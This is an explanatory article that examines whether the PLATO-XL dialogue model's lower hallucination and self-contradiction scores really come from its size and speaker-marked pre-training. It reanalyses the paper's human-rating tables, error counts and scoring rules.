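# Hallucination and self-contradiction in large dialogue models: do scale and multi-party pre-training reduce them?

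## What are hallucination and self-contradiction in a dialogue model?

A dialogue model is a program that takes in a conversation and produces the next reply. Modern ones are large neural networks that learn to reply by imitating an enormous number of human conversations. Their fluency tends to hide two kinds of error. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement about the world. A self-contradiction is a response that conflicts with itself or with what the same speaker said earlier in the conversation. Bao, He and colleagues (2021) reported in *PLATO-XL* that an 11-billion-parameter model from the Chinese technology company Baidu had greatly reduced both. To judge that claim, readers need to know how such a model produces a reply, what counts as each error, and what makes a model larger.

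### How a dialogue model produces a reply

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The English version of PLATO-XL has a vocabulary of about 8,000 of them. The network reads the conversation so far, known as the context, and computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that it comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply r, made of tokens r₁ to r_T, given a context c, is therefore a product:

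p(r | c) = p(r₁ | c) × p(r₂ | c, r₁) × … × p(r_T | c, r₁, …, r_T₋₁)

The network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine each of these probabilities. During training, the network receives real conversations, and an algorithm slightly changes the parameters to make the tokens in the human's actual next reply more probable. Formally, the algorithm minimises the average of −log p(r | c).

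Pre-training is the first and by far the largest round of training. Dialogue models are pre-trained mostly on social media. Comments on the discussion site Reddit form a tree, with replies branching off replies. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, treated each path from the first post to a last reply as one conversation, joined its turns into a single long text, and trained a Microsoft model to predict that text token by token. They collected 147 million such conversations. A path may involve two people or several, and that number matters for self-contradiction.

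After pre-training, a model often goes through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller, cleaner dataset. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) pre-trained Facebook's Blender model on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned it on collections of conversations that paid crowdworkers held to display personality, knowledge and empathy. The largest collection had 194,000 utterances.

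The training objective has no term for truth. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, describes language models in general as absorbing inaccuracies and fiction along with facts, without an explicit mechanism for telling them apart. The objective has no term for consistency either. A model gets whatever consistency it has from imitating people, who mostly do not contradict themselves from one sentence to the next.

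A short context can also cause contradictions. Blender reads at most 128 tokens of history, perhaps a hundred words, so it cannot take into account anything said before that. PLATO-XL reads up to 896 tokens. A longer context removes this cause of contradiction but leaves others. Roller and colleagues describe a chatbot that asks what pets a user has after the user has mentioned having a dog. This can happen even when the remark is still within the 128 tokens. They attribute it to the model's failure to infer from the remark that the question is pointless.

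The rule for picking tokens also affects whether a model contradicts itself. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked Meena, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters, "Why do you like the ocean?" With beam search, which looks for the most probable whole reply, seven of the top ten replies were variants of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." With random sampling, the same network gave ordinary answers about snorkelling and waves. Error counts therefore depend on both the model and its picking rule.

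In *PLATO* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2019), an early Baidu model wrote several candidate replies to someone who planned to walk into the Appalachian mountains and never come back. In one candidate the speaker had been to the Appalachians a few times, and in another the speaker had never been. This is not yet a self-contradiction, because the user would see only one candidate. But the model has no fixed biography to draw on, so its next turn could easily follow the other version.

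### Two errors and two ways of checking

Suppose a user mentions an upcoming trip to Australia. The chatbot replies that it loves Sydney, the capital, and goes there every winter. A few turns later, the user asks which beach it likes best, and the chatbot says it has never been to Australia.

The first reply contains a hallucination because Australia's capital is Canberra, which a reader can check in an atlas without considering the rest of the conversation. The last reply contradicts the first about where the model spends its winters. No fact about Australia can show this, but a reader can see it from the transcript alone.

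Hallucination and self-contradiction can each occur in a reply without the other. A chatbot that calls Sydney the capital of Australia in every reply is consistent but wrong each time. If it later says the capital is Canberra, the new reply is correct but contradicts the earlier ones. This is an improvement for the user, although openly correcting the mistake would be better than silently changing the answer. A fall in one error rate is therefore weak evidence of a fall in the other.

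In the PLATO-XL paper, Bao and colleagues use "hallucination" for "plausible statements with factual errors" and call self-contradiction "inconsistency". Other papers define the terms differently. An older scheme, set out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), comes from tasks such as summarising, where the model works from a source document. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the document, and an extrinsic one adds something that cannot be verified from the document but may well be true. A newer scheme, adopted in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the model was given. Some papers, such as *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), count self-contradiction as a faithfulness hallucination.

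*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures, and it treats hallucination and factual error as distinct concepts. Two papers can therefore both report a "hallucination rate" but count different things.

### Three kinds of self-contradiction

*CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a collection of Chinese conversations for testing contradiction detectors, sorts contradictions by what the reply conflicts with. In the simplest case, a reply contradicts itself. For example, a chatbot asked whether it has children answers, "No, I only have a daughter." Meena's replies about the ocean seem to have the same fault, though they could charitably be read as a figure of speech, and one of the ten adds, "There's a difference."

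A contradiction against the history occurs when a reply conflicts with an earlier turn. Such contradictions made up 54% of the cases that Zheng and colleagues found by reading 200 conversations. One of their chatbots says it is in Beijing and, one exchange later, says it is in Shanghai. Other cases are harder to see because the earlier reply has to be read with its question. For example, a chatbot answers "Dogs, cats" when asked which animals it likes, then names cats when asked which animals it dislikes. Automatic checkers have the same difficulty. *VISTA* (2025), which uses language models to verify conversations claim by claim, reports that the models, when given the full dialogue history, caught contradictions they had previously missed.

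In role confusion, the model replies as if it were the other participant. In one of the Chinese examples, the chatbot tells the user that it is about to start the third year of junior high school, and asks about the user. The user only mumbles. The chatbot then answers its own question as if it were the user, saying that it is older than the user and about to start the third year of senior high. The two school years also conflict, but Zheng and colleagues class the case as role confusion because the reply would make sense coming from the user. Speaker labels in the training data should most obviously help prevent this kind of error, out of the three.

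*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a later Google dialogue model, measures "role consistency", meaning whether a reply suits a role the developers have assigned, such as teaching people about animals. The paper distinguishes this from consistency with the model's own earlier replies. A chatbot can stay in its role throughout a conversation and still contradict itself repeatedly.

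### What "scale" bundles together

People often call a model large when they mean that it has many parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, define scale as three quantities: the number of parameters N, the size of the training data D, and the amount of computation C. The three are linked. Running one token through the network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. If D counts every token the model processes in training, repeats included, this gives

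C ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula makes for some surprising rankings. PLATO-XL has 11 billion parameters and processed 150 billion tokens in training, which comes to about 10²² operations. Meena has less than a quarter of the parameters, but it went through its training text 164 times and processed about 10 trillion tokens, so its total is roughly 1.6 × 10²³. By parameters PLATO-XL is the larger model by a factor of four. By computation Meena is larger by a factor of about sixteen. (The formula is approximate and the two networks differ in design, so the second factor is only a rough one.)

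Parameter count alone can also be a misleading guide to a model's quality. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with more computation to use most of it for larger models and comparatively little for more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) overturned that advice after experiments with more than 400 models, and recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion. Its test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and used the same computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, but it was trained on about four times as much text and beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

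Versions of the same model may not give a clean comparison either. Zhang and colleagues trained the two smaller versions of DialoGPT for up to five passes through the data and the largest for at most three, so the versions differ in training as well as in size. Blender gives a better comparison, because Roller and colleagues trained its 2.7 and 9.4 billion parameter versions on about 100 billion tokens each, with the same batch size and number of steps. But by the formula, the larger version still received about three and a half times the computation. An experimenter cannot change only one of size, data and computation. If the data is fixed, a larger model takes more computation, and if the computation is fixed, it trains on less text.

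When finished models come from different laboratories, it is hard to tell why one makes fewer errors than another. PLATO-XL and Blender differ in number of parameters, amount of training text, how much of the conversation they read, and how their developers prepared the data. Any one or several of these differences could explain why one model makes fewer errors. Identifying the cause requires an experiment that trains two models that differ in only one respect. When that difference is a component the researchers removed, the experiment is called an ablation.

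### From DialoGPT to general assistants

Most of the evidence on these two errors in the PLATO-XL period comes from a short series of models. DialoGPT started from GPT-2, OpenAI's general language model, and continued its training on Reddit. Google's Meena was larger and was trained directly on conversations. Facebook's Blender added fine-tuning for conversational skills. Baidu's PLATO was designed to handle the many suitable replies that one remark can have. *PLATO-2* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2020) used staged training to enlarge the model to 1.6 billion parameters, and PLATO-XL increased that to 11 billion. Thoppilan and colleagues then pre-trained Google's LaMDA on web documents as well as dialogue, unlike Meena and Blender, and used nearly 40 times as many words as Meena. Developers of today's general assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, also train on more than dialogue. They use many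 kinds of documents and instructions with good answers, and conversation is only one part of the material.

| Model | Developer | Parameters, largest version | Pre-training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT (2019) | Microsoft | 762 million | 147 million conversations |
| PLATO (2019) | Baidu | 132 million | 8.3 million context–reply pairs |
| Meena (2020) | Google | 2.6 billion | 867 million context–reply pairs |
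| Blender (2020) | Facebook | 9.4 billion | 1.5 billion comments |
| PLATO-2 (2020) | Baidu | 1.6 billion | 684 million context–reply pairs (English) |
| PLATO-XL (2021) | Baidu | 11 billion | 811 million context–reply pairs (English) |
| LaMDA (2022) | Google | 137 billion | 1.12 billion dialogues and 2.97 billion documents |

Results on the older models in this table may not carry over to current assistants. A model that learned mainly from Reddit threads and read a hundred words of conversation history had reasons to err that a current assistant lacks. The errors have also changed. The chatbots of 2020 mostly contradicted themselves about their own invented lives. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test for spoken assistants, lists conflicting cost estimates, historical dates and dietary advice as contradictions to look for, along with lapses from a persona. Contradictions can also be much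 subtler than Beijing versus Shanghai. *RankJudge* (2026), a system that writes flawed conversations to test automatic judges, has its simulated assistant call something the "primary factor" in one turn and "one of several factors" in a later one.

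## What did the PLATO-XL paper claim, and what did it test?

Bao and colleagues claimed that PLATO-XL hallucinated and contradicted itself far less. In their introduction, they wrote that it hallucinates less because it absorbs common knowledge in its "huge parameters", and contradicts itself less because it was pre-trained on conversations with every speaker marked. In their conclusion, they no longer matched each cause to one problem, writing that both problems were "alleviated remarkably" and that this was "mainly attributed to the implicit knowledge absorbed in the tremendous parameters" and to the multi-party pre-training. The paper's experiments test whether the errors fell much better than they test why.

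### The puzzle about size

In 2021 it was unclear whether larger dialogue models held better conversations. Bao and colleagues pointed to two families of models in which the largest version was not the best. They described the 345-million-parameter version of DialoGPT as better than the 117-million and 762-million versions. Blender's 2.7-billion-parameter version did better with human raters than its 9.4-billion version.

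Both reversals are weaker than that summary suggests. Zhang and colleagues automatically scored DialoGPT's replies by how closely they matched people's replies to the same Reddit posts. With beam search, the 345-million-parameter version narrowly beat the larger one on BLEU-4, a score based on matching runs of up to four words (7.92% against 7.57%). When they trained both versions from scratch and didn't use beam search, the larger one led (5.19% against 4.59%). In 6,000 paired judgments of relevance, human judges preferred each version 45% of the time and rated the rest as ties. The results for informativeness and human-likeness were just as close.

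For Blender, Roller and colleagues collected conversations between people and each model, then asked raters which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. The 2.7-billion-parameter version beat the larger one in 56% of direct comparisons. They did not report whether this difference was statistically significant, but in another comparison, with about 140 trials, they found that a 57–43 split was not. When raters chose which speaker sounded more human, the two versions beat Google's Meena 65% and 66% of the time. Roller and colleagues concluded only that the larger model had no clear win.

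None of these results concerns false statements or contradictions. Roller and colleagues noticed fewer contradictions in their larger models but published no counts. A larger model could therefore make fewer errors than a smaller one without being more engaging.

Bao and colleagues argued that conversation quality may keep improving with model size if the pre-training suits the data. Social media threads involve several people, and they thought a model that cannot tell the speakers apart mixes up what each has said about themselves. They therefore used role embeddings, learned vectors that identify which speaker produced each token. PLATO-XL combined this change with an increase in parameters.

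### The model

PLATO-XL is two models of the same design, one English and one Chinese, each with 11 billion parameters in 72 layers. The English model learned from 811 million training pairs drawn from Reddit comments from December 2005 to December 2019, and the Chinese model learned from 1.2 billion pairs from public social media. Each model processed 150 billion tokens in batches of 2 million, so training updated its parameters about 75,000 times. Training ran on 256 graphics processors, and the engineers divided the parameters among them because no single processor had enough memory for the whole job.

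PLATO-XL uses a single network to process the conversation and generate the reply, whereas Blender uses a separate network for each. Bao and colleagues chose this design because it makes better use of computation and parameters. They describe no fine-tuning for open-ended chat, so PLATO-XL apparently got its scores after training on social media alone. The English version of PLATO-2, by contrast, was fine-tuned on the same crowdworker conversations as Blender.

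### Three rounds of human rating

Bao and colleagues relied mainly on human raters, because automatic scores agree poorly with human judgment in open-ended chat. Two of their three evaluations, one in English and one in Chinese, used self-chat, in which one model plays both sides of a conversation. Each chat started from a random topic and ran for five rounds. Three crowdworkers rated each of 50 chats per model, and the majority decided each score. The raters marked individual replies for hallucination and for inconsistency, the paper's term for self-contradiction. They also rated coherence, informativeness and engagingness from 0 to 2.

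The English comparison models were DialoGPT, PLATO-2 and Blender. The Chinese ones, which differed greatly in size, were CDial-GPT, ProphetNet-X, EVA and a small Chinese version of PLATO-2.

The third evaluation compared the Chinese PLATO-XL with four commercial chatbots: Microsoft's XiaoIce, Turing Robot, and the smart-speaker assistants Tmall Genie and Xiao AI. Baidu's in-house annotation team talked with each bot on 20 popular topics, such as travel and films, for 7 to 14 rounds. Crowdworkers then rated the transcripts. This setting is more realistic than self-chat but less controlled. The annotators presumably knew which bot was Baidu's and could have unintentionally steered the conversations accordingly. They also had to speak aloud to Tmall Genie and Xiao AI, so misheard questions may have lowered those two bots' scores. The paper lists no parameter counts for the commercial bots, so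 this evaluation can't show whether size made a difference.

The table gives the scores for the two errors, and lower scores are better. The numbers in brackets are error counts worked out from the self-chat scores.

| Evaluation | Model | Parameters | Hallucination | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English self-chat | DialoGPT | 345 million | 0.516 (129) | 0.508 (127) |
| | PLATO-2 | 1.6 billion | 0.152 (38) | 0.068 (17) |
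| | Blender | 2.7 billion | 0.128 (32) | 0.084 (21) |
| | PLATO-XL | 11 billion | 0.024 (6) | 0.024 (6) |
| Chinese self-chat | CDial-GPT | 95 million | 0.388 (97) | 0.104 (26) |
| | PLATO-2 | 336 million | 0.056 (14) | 0.016 (4) |
| | ProphetNet-X | 379 million | 0.296 (74) | 0.048 (12) |
| | EVA | 2.8 billion | 0.356 (89) | 0.032 (8) |
| | PLATO-XL | 11 billion | 0.016 (4) | 0.004 (1) |
| Chinese human-bot chat | XiaoIce | not given | 0.340 | 0.119 |
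| | Turing Robot | not given | 0.287 | 0.048 |
| | Tmall Genie | not given | 0.301 | 0.052 |
| | Xiao AI | not given | 0.194 | 0.050 |
| | PLATO-XL | 11 billion | 0.042 | 0.012 |

PLATO-XL has the lowest score in every comparison. The scores are rates per response, so replies that state no facts still count in the total. The scoring rules also count some incoherent replies as hallucinations, so DialoGPT's 0.516 does not mean that half its replies contained a false fact.

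### How many errors lie behind the scores

Each score is an average of zeros and ones, so a reader who knows the number of replies can calculate the number of errors. All the self-chat scores in the table are multiples of 0.004, or 1/250. This matches the procedure in the PLATO-2 paper, which PLATO-XL's self-chats follow. Bao and colleagues used chats of ten utterances in that paper and asked raters to score only one of the two speakers, so each chat had five rated replies and fifty chats make 250.

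In English, PLATO-XL hallucinated in 6 replies, PLATO-2 in 38 and Blender in 32. Small counts like these vary by chance, and a 95% confidence interval shows roughly which underlying rates are compatible with each count. The interval is about 1.1% to 5.1% for PLATO-XL, 11.3% to 20.2% for PLATO-2 and 9.2% to 17.5% for Blender. PLATO-XL's interval does not overlap with either of the others.

The calculation treats the 250 replies as independent, which they are not. Five of them come from each chat, and a model that starts out with a wrong idea about a topic may repeat it. If ρ is the correlation between replies in the same chat, the replies carry about as much information as

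250 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent ones. The paper gives no value for ρ. At 0.25, to take an illustrative figure, the 250 replies would be worth 125, and the intervals would widen to 0.8–6.8% for PLATO-XL and 10.0–22.5% for PLATO-2. They would still not overlap. The English result on hallucination is fairly robust.

The evidence on self-contradiction is weaker. In English, PLATO-XL had 6 inconsistent replies, PLATO-2 had 17 and Blender had 21. If PLATO-XL and PLATO-2 were equally prone to contradiction, a gap at least as large as theirs would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and more often if contradictions cluster within chats. The gap between PLATO-XL and Blender is harder to attribute to chance.

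In Chinese, raters found 1 inconsistent reply from PLATO-XL and 4 from PLATO-2. If the two models were equally consistent, and each of the five errors was as likely to come from one as from the other, a split at least this uneven would happen three times in eight. The raters found too few contradictions to tell the models apart. The hallucination counts, 4 against 14, are better evidence, but only about as strong as the English result on contradiction.

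The evaluation with commercial bots involved fewer replies. PLATO-XL's scores fit a total of 168 replies, of which 7 contained hallucinations and 2 were inconsistent. The scores of Xiao AI, the best of the commercial bots on hallucination, fit 160 replies, of which 31 contained hallucinations and 8 were inconsistent. The difference in hallucination is again large (intervals of about 2.0–8.3% and 14.0–26.2%), but the difference in inconsistency is based on only a few replies.

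The tables show that PLATO-XL made fewer factual errors in short chats than the rival models in each evaluation, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. It probably also contradicted itself less than the English rivals, but there is almost no evidence on whether it did so less than the best Chinese rival.

The scores are safe to compare only within a table, because some raters can be much harsher than others. For example, the Chinese PLATO-XL scored 1.94 out of 2 for engagingness in its own paper, but 1.24 in self-chats for *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback* (2022).

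### Did size and speaker marking cause the difference?

The paper reports no ablation of the speaker marking and no smaller model trained by the same recipe, so its results cannot be attributed to either speaker marking or scale. Training a second model with 11 billion parameters would have been very expensive, but two small models, one with speaker marking and one without, would have been enough for a first test of the marking.

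The paper instead compares PLATO-XL with its rivals, but they differ in one way that could matter a great deal for self-contradiction. PLATO-XL's context window is seven times as long as the 128-token window of Blender and PLATO-2. By Roller and colleagues' count, a Blender reply averages about 21 tokens, so about six replies fill its window. In a chat of ten utterances, Blender would generate its last few replies without access to the beginning, while PLATO-XL would have the whole chat. Some of the rivals' contradictions may therefore have occurred because earlier utterances were outside the window, a problem that a longer window would fix without extra parameters or speaker marking.

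Fine-tuning is another difference, and it could have raised the rival models' error rates. In many of the crowdworkers' conversations used for fine-tuning, people talk about an invented persona, and in others they discuss a topic using facts from Wikipedia. A model trained on these conversations may volunteer more details about itself and the world, giving it more chances to be wrong. The PLATO-XL paper didn't test this, and fine-tuning on careful conversations could equally have reduced errors.

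At least one difference favours a rival model, PLATO-2, which writes 20 candidate replies and uses a separate network to pick the one that best fits the conversation. This should remove some contradictions. PLATO-XL still scored better in English, but that result doesn't show which of its features was responsible.

Bao and colleagues do not report the decoding settings (the rules for picking tokens) for any of the models. In *EVA2.0*, Gu, Wen and colleagues (2022) compared several such rules on a single Chinese model and found that requiring a minimum reply length made it contradict itself more. They noted that English models had not shown the same problem.

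Bao and colleagues also left out the most informative comparison, with the 9.4-billion-parameter Blender. They chose the 2.7-billion version because it had the best ratings of the three Blender models, but the 9.4-billion version was close to PLATO-XL in size and had no speaker marking. If it had made many more errors than PLATO-XL, size would have been an unlikely explanation, and the case for PLATO-XL's other design choices would have been stronger. If it had made about as few, size would have looked more important. Roller and colleagues had noticed fewer contradictions in their larger models, so the 9.4-billion version may also have contradicted itself less than the 2.7-billion one.

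The Chinese results show that size alone does not determine how the models rank. EVA, with 2.8 billion parameters, hallucinated in 89 replies, while the Chinese PLATO-2, with 336 million, hallucinated in 14. EVA also did worse than ProphetNet-X, which is only slightly larger than PLATO-2.

Gu and colleagues, who built EVA's successor, found a likely reason for EVA's weakness in its training data. They measured how well the replies in the data fitted what came before them. EVA's data scored 55, while a cleaned dataset they made scored 94 with less than a third as much text. A model with only 300 million parameters, trained on the cleaned data, roughly matched the original EVA on automatic scores, though a better decoding rule may have helped. EVA was weak for reasons that had little to do with its size, so PLATO-XL's large margin over it is poor evidence that scale helps.

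The paper's closest approach to a fair test of model size is its comparison of the two Chinese PLATO models. The same laboratory built both and trained each on 1.2 billion samples of Chinese social media. PLATO-XL has about 33 times as many parameters and made 4 factual errors, while the smaller model made 14. This is consistent with the claim that more parameters reduce hallucination. But the models also differ in how much of the conversation they take as input, how they mark speakers and how they select a reply, so the comparison cannot show whether size caused the difference.

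In *PanGu-Bot*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner comparison at a smaller scale. They trained two Chinese language models from the same family, with 350 million and 2.6 billion parameters, on the same dialogues for the same number of tokens. The hallucination rates were 10.4% and 10.1% in self-chat, and 3.7% and 3.2% in 80 conversations with people, where the difference was about two replies in 400. A more than sevenfold increase in parameters therefore made almost no difference to factual errors in chat. The effect of size might still change between 2.6 and 11 billion parameters, but the result is a reason not to assume that size explains PLATO-XL's scores.

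### Is there direct evidence for the mechanisms?

Bao and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Roberts and colleagues to support the idea that more parameters reduce hallucination. Bao's team did not check whether PLATO-XL had stored more knowledge than its rivals. The obvious way to check would have been to ask all the models the same factual questions.

Mi and colleagues tested several Chinese chatbots on questions that schoolchildren could answer, such as who invented the light bulb. Baidu's PLATO, which they reached through the messaging service WeChat, got 23.8% right and EVA got 3.6%. Both sizes of PanGu-Bot got 73.8%. PLATO's score is a rough guide at best, because Mi and colleagues do not specify which version they used and the service blocked some topics. The comparison between EVA and PanGu-Bot is more informative. The smaller PanGu-Bot has an eighth of EVA's parameters, but it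 began as a general language model and its dialogue training included questions with answers.

Gu and colleagues saw a similar effect. A dialogue model they trained from scratch on conversations answered 16% of their factual questions correctly. When they started from a model already trained on long documents, it answered 50% correctly, although its ordinary conversation became slightly worse. A model can only store facts that are in its training text, and social media is not rich in facts. The claim that PLATO-XL's parameters hold "massive knowledge" therefore needs evidence of what the model learned as well as its size.

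The direct evidence in the PLATO-XL paper is sample conversations. In two English self-chats, the model discusses nuclear energy and the Mariana Trench in some depth, which Bao and colleagues take as a sign of how much knowledge its parameters hold. In one chat, one speaker keeps asking questions like a curious learner, and the other answers like an expert, with a little impatience. Bao and colleagues credit the multi-party pre-training for keeping the two characters distinct.

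The paper labels these example conversations "cherry-picked". Selected conversations can show that a model is capable of something, but not how often it succeeds. They also can't show whether speaker marking was responsible, because there are no matching conversations from a version without it. Every chat in the evaluations has just two participants. Multi-party training may well help in those chats, but the evaluations never test the model with several speakers, where telling them apart is hardest.

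Baidu released the English model and its code, so outside researchers could pursue some of these questions. Mi and colleagues could not include the Chinese PLATO-XL in their chat evaluations because Baidu had not released the model or, they wrote, an online interface for testing it.

Baidu's team later attached less importance to size. In *PLATO-K*, Bao, He and colleagues (2022) doubled the parameters to 22 billion and increased training from 150 billion to 200 billion tokens. In a footnote, they described these and other technical changes as bringing "minor improvements", citing previous studies and their own preliminary experiments but giving no figures. They credited most of the new model's advantage over PLATO-XL to different training material, which included news, books and encyclopedias, and to its ability to search for information. They also wrote that a model can fit only common knowledge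 into its limited parameters, and that it mixes up similar people and things because it leaves out rarer facts.

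## How do human raters count these errors, and what can the scores hide?

The case for PLATO-XL depends on crowdworkers who read transcripts and marked replies as wrong or contradictory. Their instructions matter because many replies they marked as hallucinations probably contained no false statement about the world.

### PLATO-XL's scoring rules

Raters following Bao and colleagues' rules give a reply 1 for inconsistency if it conflicts with the context or contains a logical conflict, and 0 otherwise. The context includes what the other speaker said, so the score covers somewhat more than self-contradiction. A chatbot that forgets that the user has a dog gets the same score as one that contradicts itself about its home town.

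Raters score a reply 0 for hallucination if it is factually correct and 1 if some details are wrong. A reply also scores 1 if it gets 0 for both coherence and informativeness. Raters give 0 for coherence when a reply has nothing to do with the context, merely repeats it, obviously conflicts with it or contains a serious logical conflict. Any such reply automatically gets 0 for informativeness too, so it counts as a hallucination even if it states no false fact. A blatant self-contradiction counts twice, as an inconsistency and as a hallucination.

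The published coherence scores, which run from 0 to 2, give a rough idea of how many replies this affected. Let n₀ be the number of replies that scored 0 for coherence and n₁ the number that scored 1. Over 250 replies, the points a model lost are

L = 250 × (2 − average coherence) = 2n₀ + n₁

so n₀ can be at most L/2. Under the rules, a reply gets 1 for coherence when it contains a minor conflict, and any conflict should also count as an inconsistency. If raters applied this strictly, n₁ cannot exceed the number of inconsistent replies, I, and n₀ is at least (L − I)/2. The Chinese PLATO-2, for example, averaged 1.876 for coherence, so it lost 31 points. It had 4 inconsistent replies, which means 14 or 15 incoherent ones. Raters marked 14 of its replies as hallucinations.

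| Self-chat | Model | Replies marked as hallucinations | Estimated incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | DialoGPT | 129 | 88–151 |
| | PLATO-2 | 38 | 18–26 |
| | Blender | 32 | 19–29 |
| | PLATO-XL | 6 | 9–11 |
| Chinese | CDial-GPT | 97 | 89–101 |
| | PLATO-2 | 14 | 14–15 |
| | ProphetNet-X | 74 | 76–82 |
| | EVA | 89 | 97–100 |
| | PLATO-XL | 4 | 6 |

In four rows the estimate is higher than the number of hallucinations, which could not happen if raters had followed the rules exactly. They probably took a coherence point off some replies without marking a conflict, which would make the lower ends of the ranges too high. Even so, the two columns roughly match for every Chinese model, as do the figures for chats between people and bots, where the same calculation gives 7 or 8 incoherent replies for PLATO-XL (7 hallucinations) and 33 to 36 for Xiao AI (31 hallucinations). So the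 Chinese hallucination scores may reflect hardly any factual errors.

We can learn more about factual errors from the English scores. At most 26 of PLATO-2's 38 hallucinations can be incoherent replies, so raters must have marked at least 12 for a factual error. For Blender the minimum is 3. PLATO-XL made at most 6 factual errors and possibly none. It therefore made fewer than PLATO-2, but the difference could be as small as 6 against 12, and it could have made more or fewer than Blender. PLATO-XL's lead in the published scores is too large to be chance, but much of it may come from more coherent replies rather than fewer factual errors.

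### Errors per reply and errors per factual reply

A model can also get a low hallucination score by rarely stating facts. In the PLATO-K paper, Bao and colleagues had crowdworkers rate PLATO-XL again under rules that show when this happens. Raters first marked whether a reply contained verifiable factual information, such as "Everest is 8849 meters high" but not "I like dancing." They then checked external sources and marked whether the information was correct.

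Raters no longer counted incoherent replies as hallucinations. CDial-GPT, a weak model that appears in both papers, had hallucinated in 38.8% of its replies under the old rules. Under the new ones, raters found only one false factual reply in 250, even on topics that call for knowledge, because the model almost never stated a fact.

Each model chatted with itself about 50 chit-chat topics and 50 knowledge-intensive ones. The scores are consistent with 250 rated replies per model on each set. On chit-chat topics, only one of PLATO-XL's 250 replies (0.4%) contained a checkable fact, and it was correct. If the Chinese self-chats in the earlier paper were similar, PLATO-XL stated almost no checkable facts in them, which agrees with the estimate from the coherence scores.

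On knowledge-intensive topics, 27 of its replies (10.8%) contained a checkable fact and 17 (6.8%) were correct. The other 10 contained an error.

| Model | Parameters | Factual replies | Of these, wrong | Errors per reply | Errors per factual reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDial-GPT | 104 million | 1 | 1 | 0.4% | 100% |
| EVA2.0 | 2.8 billion | 15 | 5 | 2.0% | 33% |
| PLATO-XL | 11 billion | 27 | 10 | 4.0% | 37% |
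| PLATO-K without search | 22 billion | 107 | 23 | 9.2% | 21% |
| PLATO-K with search | 22 billion | 132 | 21 | 8.4% | 16% |

The last two columns rank the models differently. They are linked by a simple product:

errors per reply = share of replies that state a fact × share of those that are wrong

The error rate over all replies is 10.8% × 37% = 4.0% for PLATO-XL and 42.8% × 21% = 9.2% for PLATO-K without search. PLATO-K's rate is more than twice PLATO-XL's by this measure, but only a little more than half of it when counting factual replies alone. CDial-GPT ranks best on one measure and worst on the other because of a single reply.

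Errors per reply are useful for estimating how many false statements a user will meet in a chat. Errors per factual reply are more relevant to the claim that PLATO-XL's parameters hold knowledge, because a model can lower its errors per reply simply by avoiding factual statements. Even errors per factual reply are not a pure measure of knowledge, since a cautious model that mentions only famous facts will look more accurate than one that attempts obscure ones.

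The counts are small, so the 95% confidence intervals for errors per factual reply are wide, at about 15–58% for EVA2.0 and 22–56% for PLATO-XL. These ratings provide no evidence that PLATO-XL, which has four times the parameters, was more accurate, but there are too few of them to rule it out. A gap as large as the one between PLATO-XL and PLATO-K without search would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The gap in errors per reply, which favours PLATO-XL, would arise by chance about one time in fifty. Both calculations treat replies as independent, so the real evidence is somewhat weaker.

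Half of PLATO-K's pre-training text came from outside social media, and Bao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 16,000 dialogues between people, so the comparison with PLATO-XL cannot isolate the effect of size.

A factual reply can contain several claims, and a single wrong detail makes the whole reply wrong. In a sample of chatbot turns that annotators checked for *VISTA*, each turn contained 3.9 claims on average. If each claim is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, a reply with m claims contains at least one error with probability

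1 − (1 − q)^m

With q at 10% and m at 3.9, about 34% of replies would contain an error. A chatbot that gets nine claims in ten right can therefore have roughly the same error rate per factual reply as PLATO-XL. Studies that count claims will report much lower error rates than studies that count replies, even for the same model.

### How many errors do raters miss?

The rules for PLATO-XL do not tell raters to look anything up. A crowdworker who relied on memory would catch a wrong capital city but probably not a wrong depth for the Mariana Trench. The rules for PLATO-K are better because they require raters to check facts, though raters may not do so thoroughly.

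Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to use Wikipedia or Google to check how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries written by several language models. The crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary outputs. The researchers then checked a sample themselves and found errors in 20.3%.

The shortfall was larger when a hidden instruction made the models write assertively. Crowdworkers then reported an error rate of 2.2%, while the researchers found 24.6%. When the models wrote cautiously, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. Hosking and colleagues conclude that people trust confident text more. The researchers knew their own hypothesis, so their checks are not neutral, but the gaps are large.

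They also showed crowdworkers some outputs that answered a different request. These were off topic but no more likely to be false. Although crowdworkers were told to judge each kind of error separately, they marked these outputs more often for factual errors and self-contradiction. Raters who decide that a reply is bad seem to find other faults in it. The models compared with PLATO-XL were less coherent, so this habit could have raised their error counts even without the rule that counts incoherence as hallucination. If PLATO-XL also sounded more knowledgeable, its errors were easier to miss. Both biases would favour PLATO-XL, though nobody has measured them for these models.

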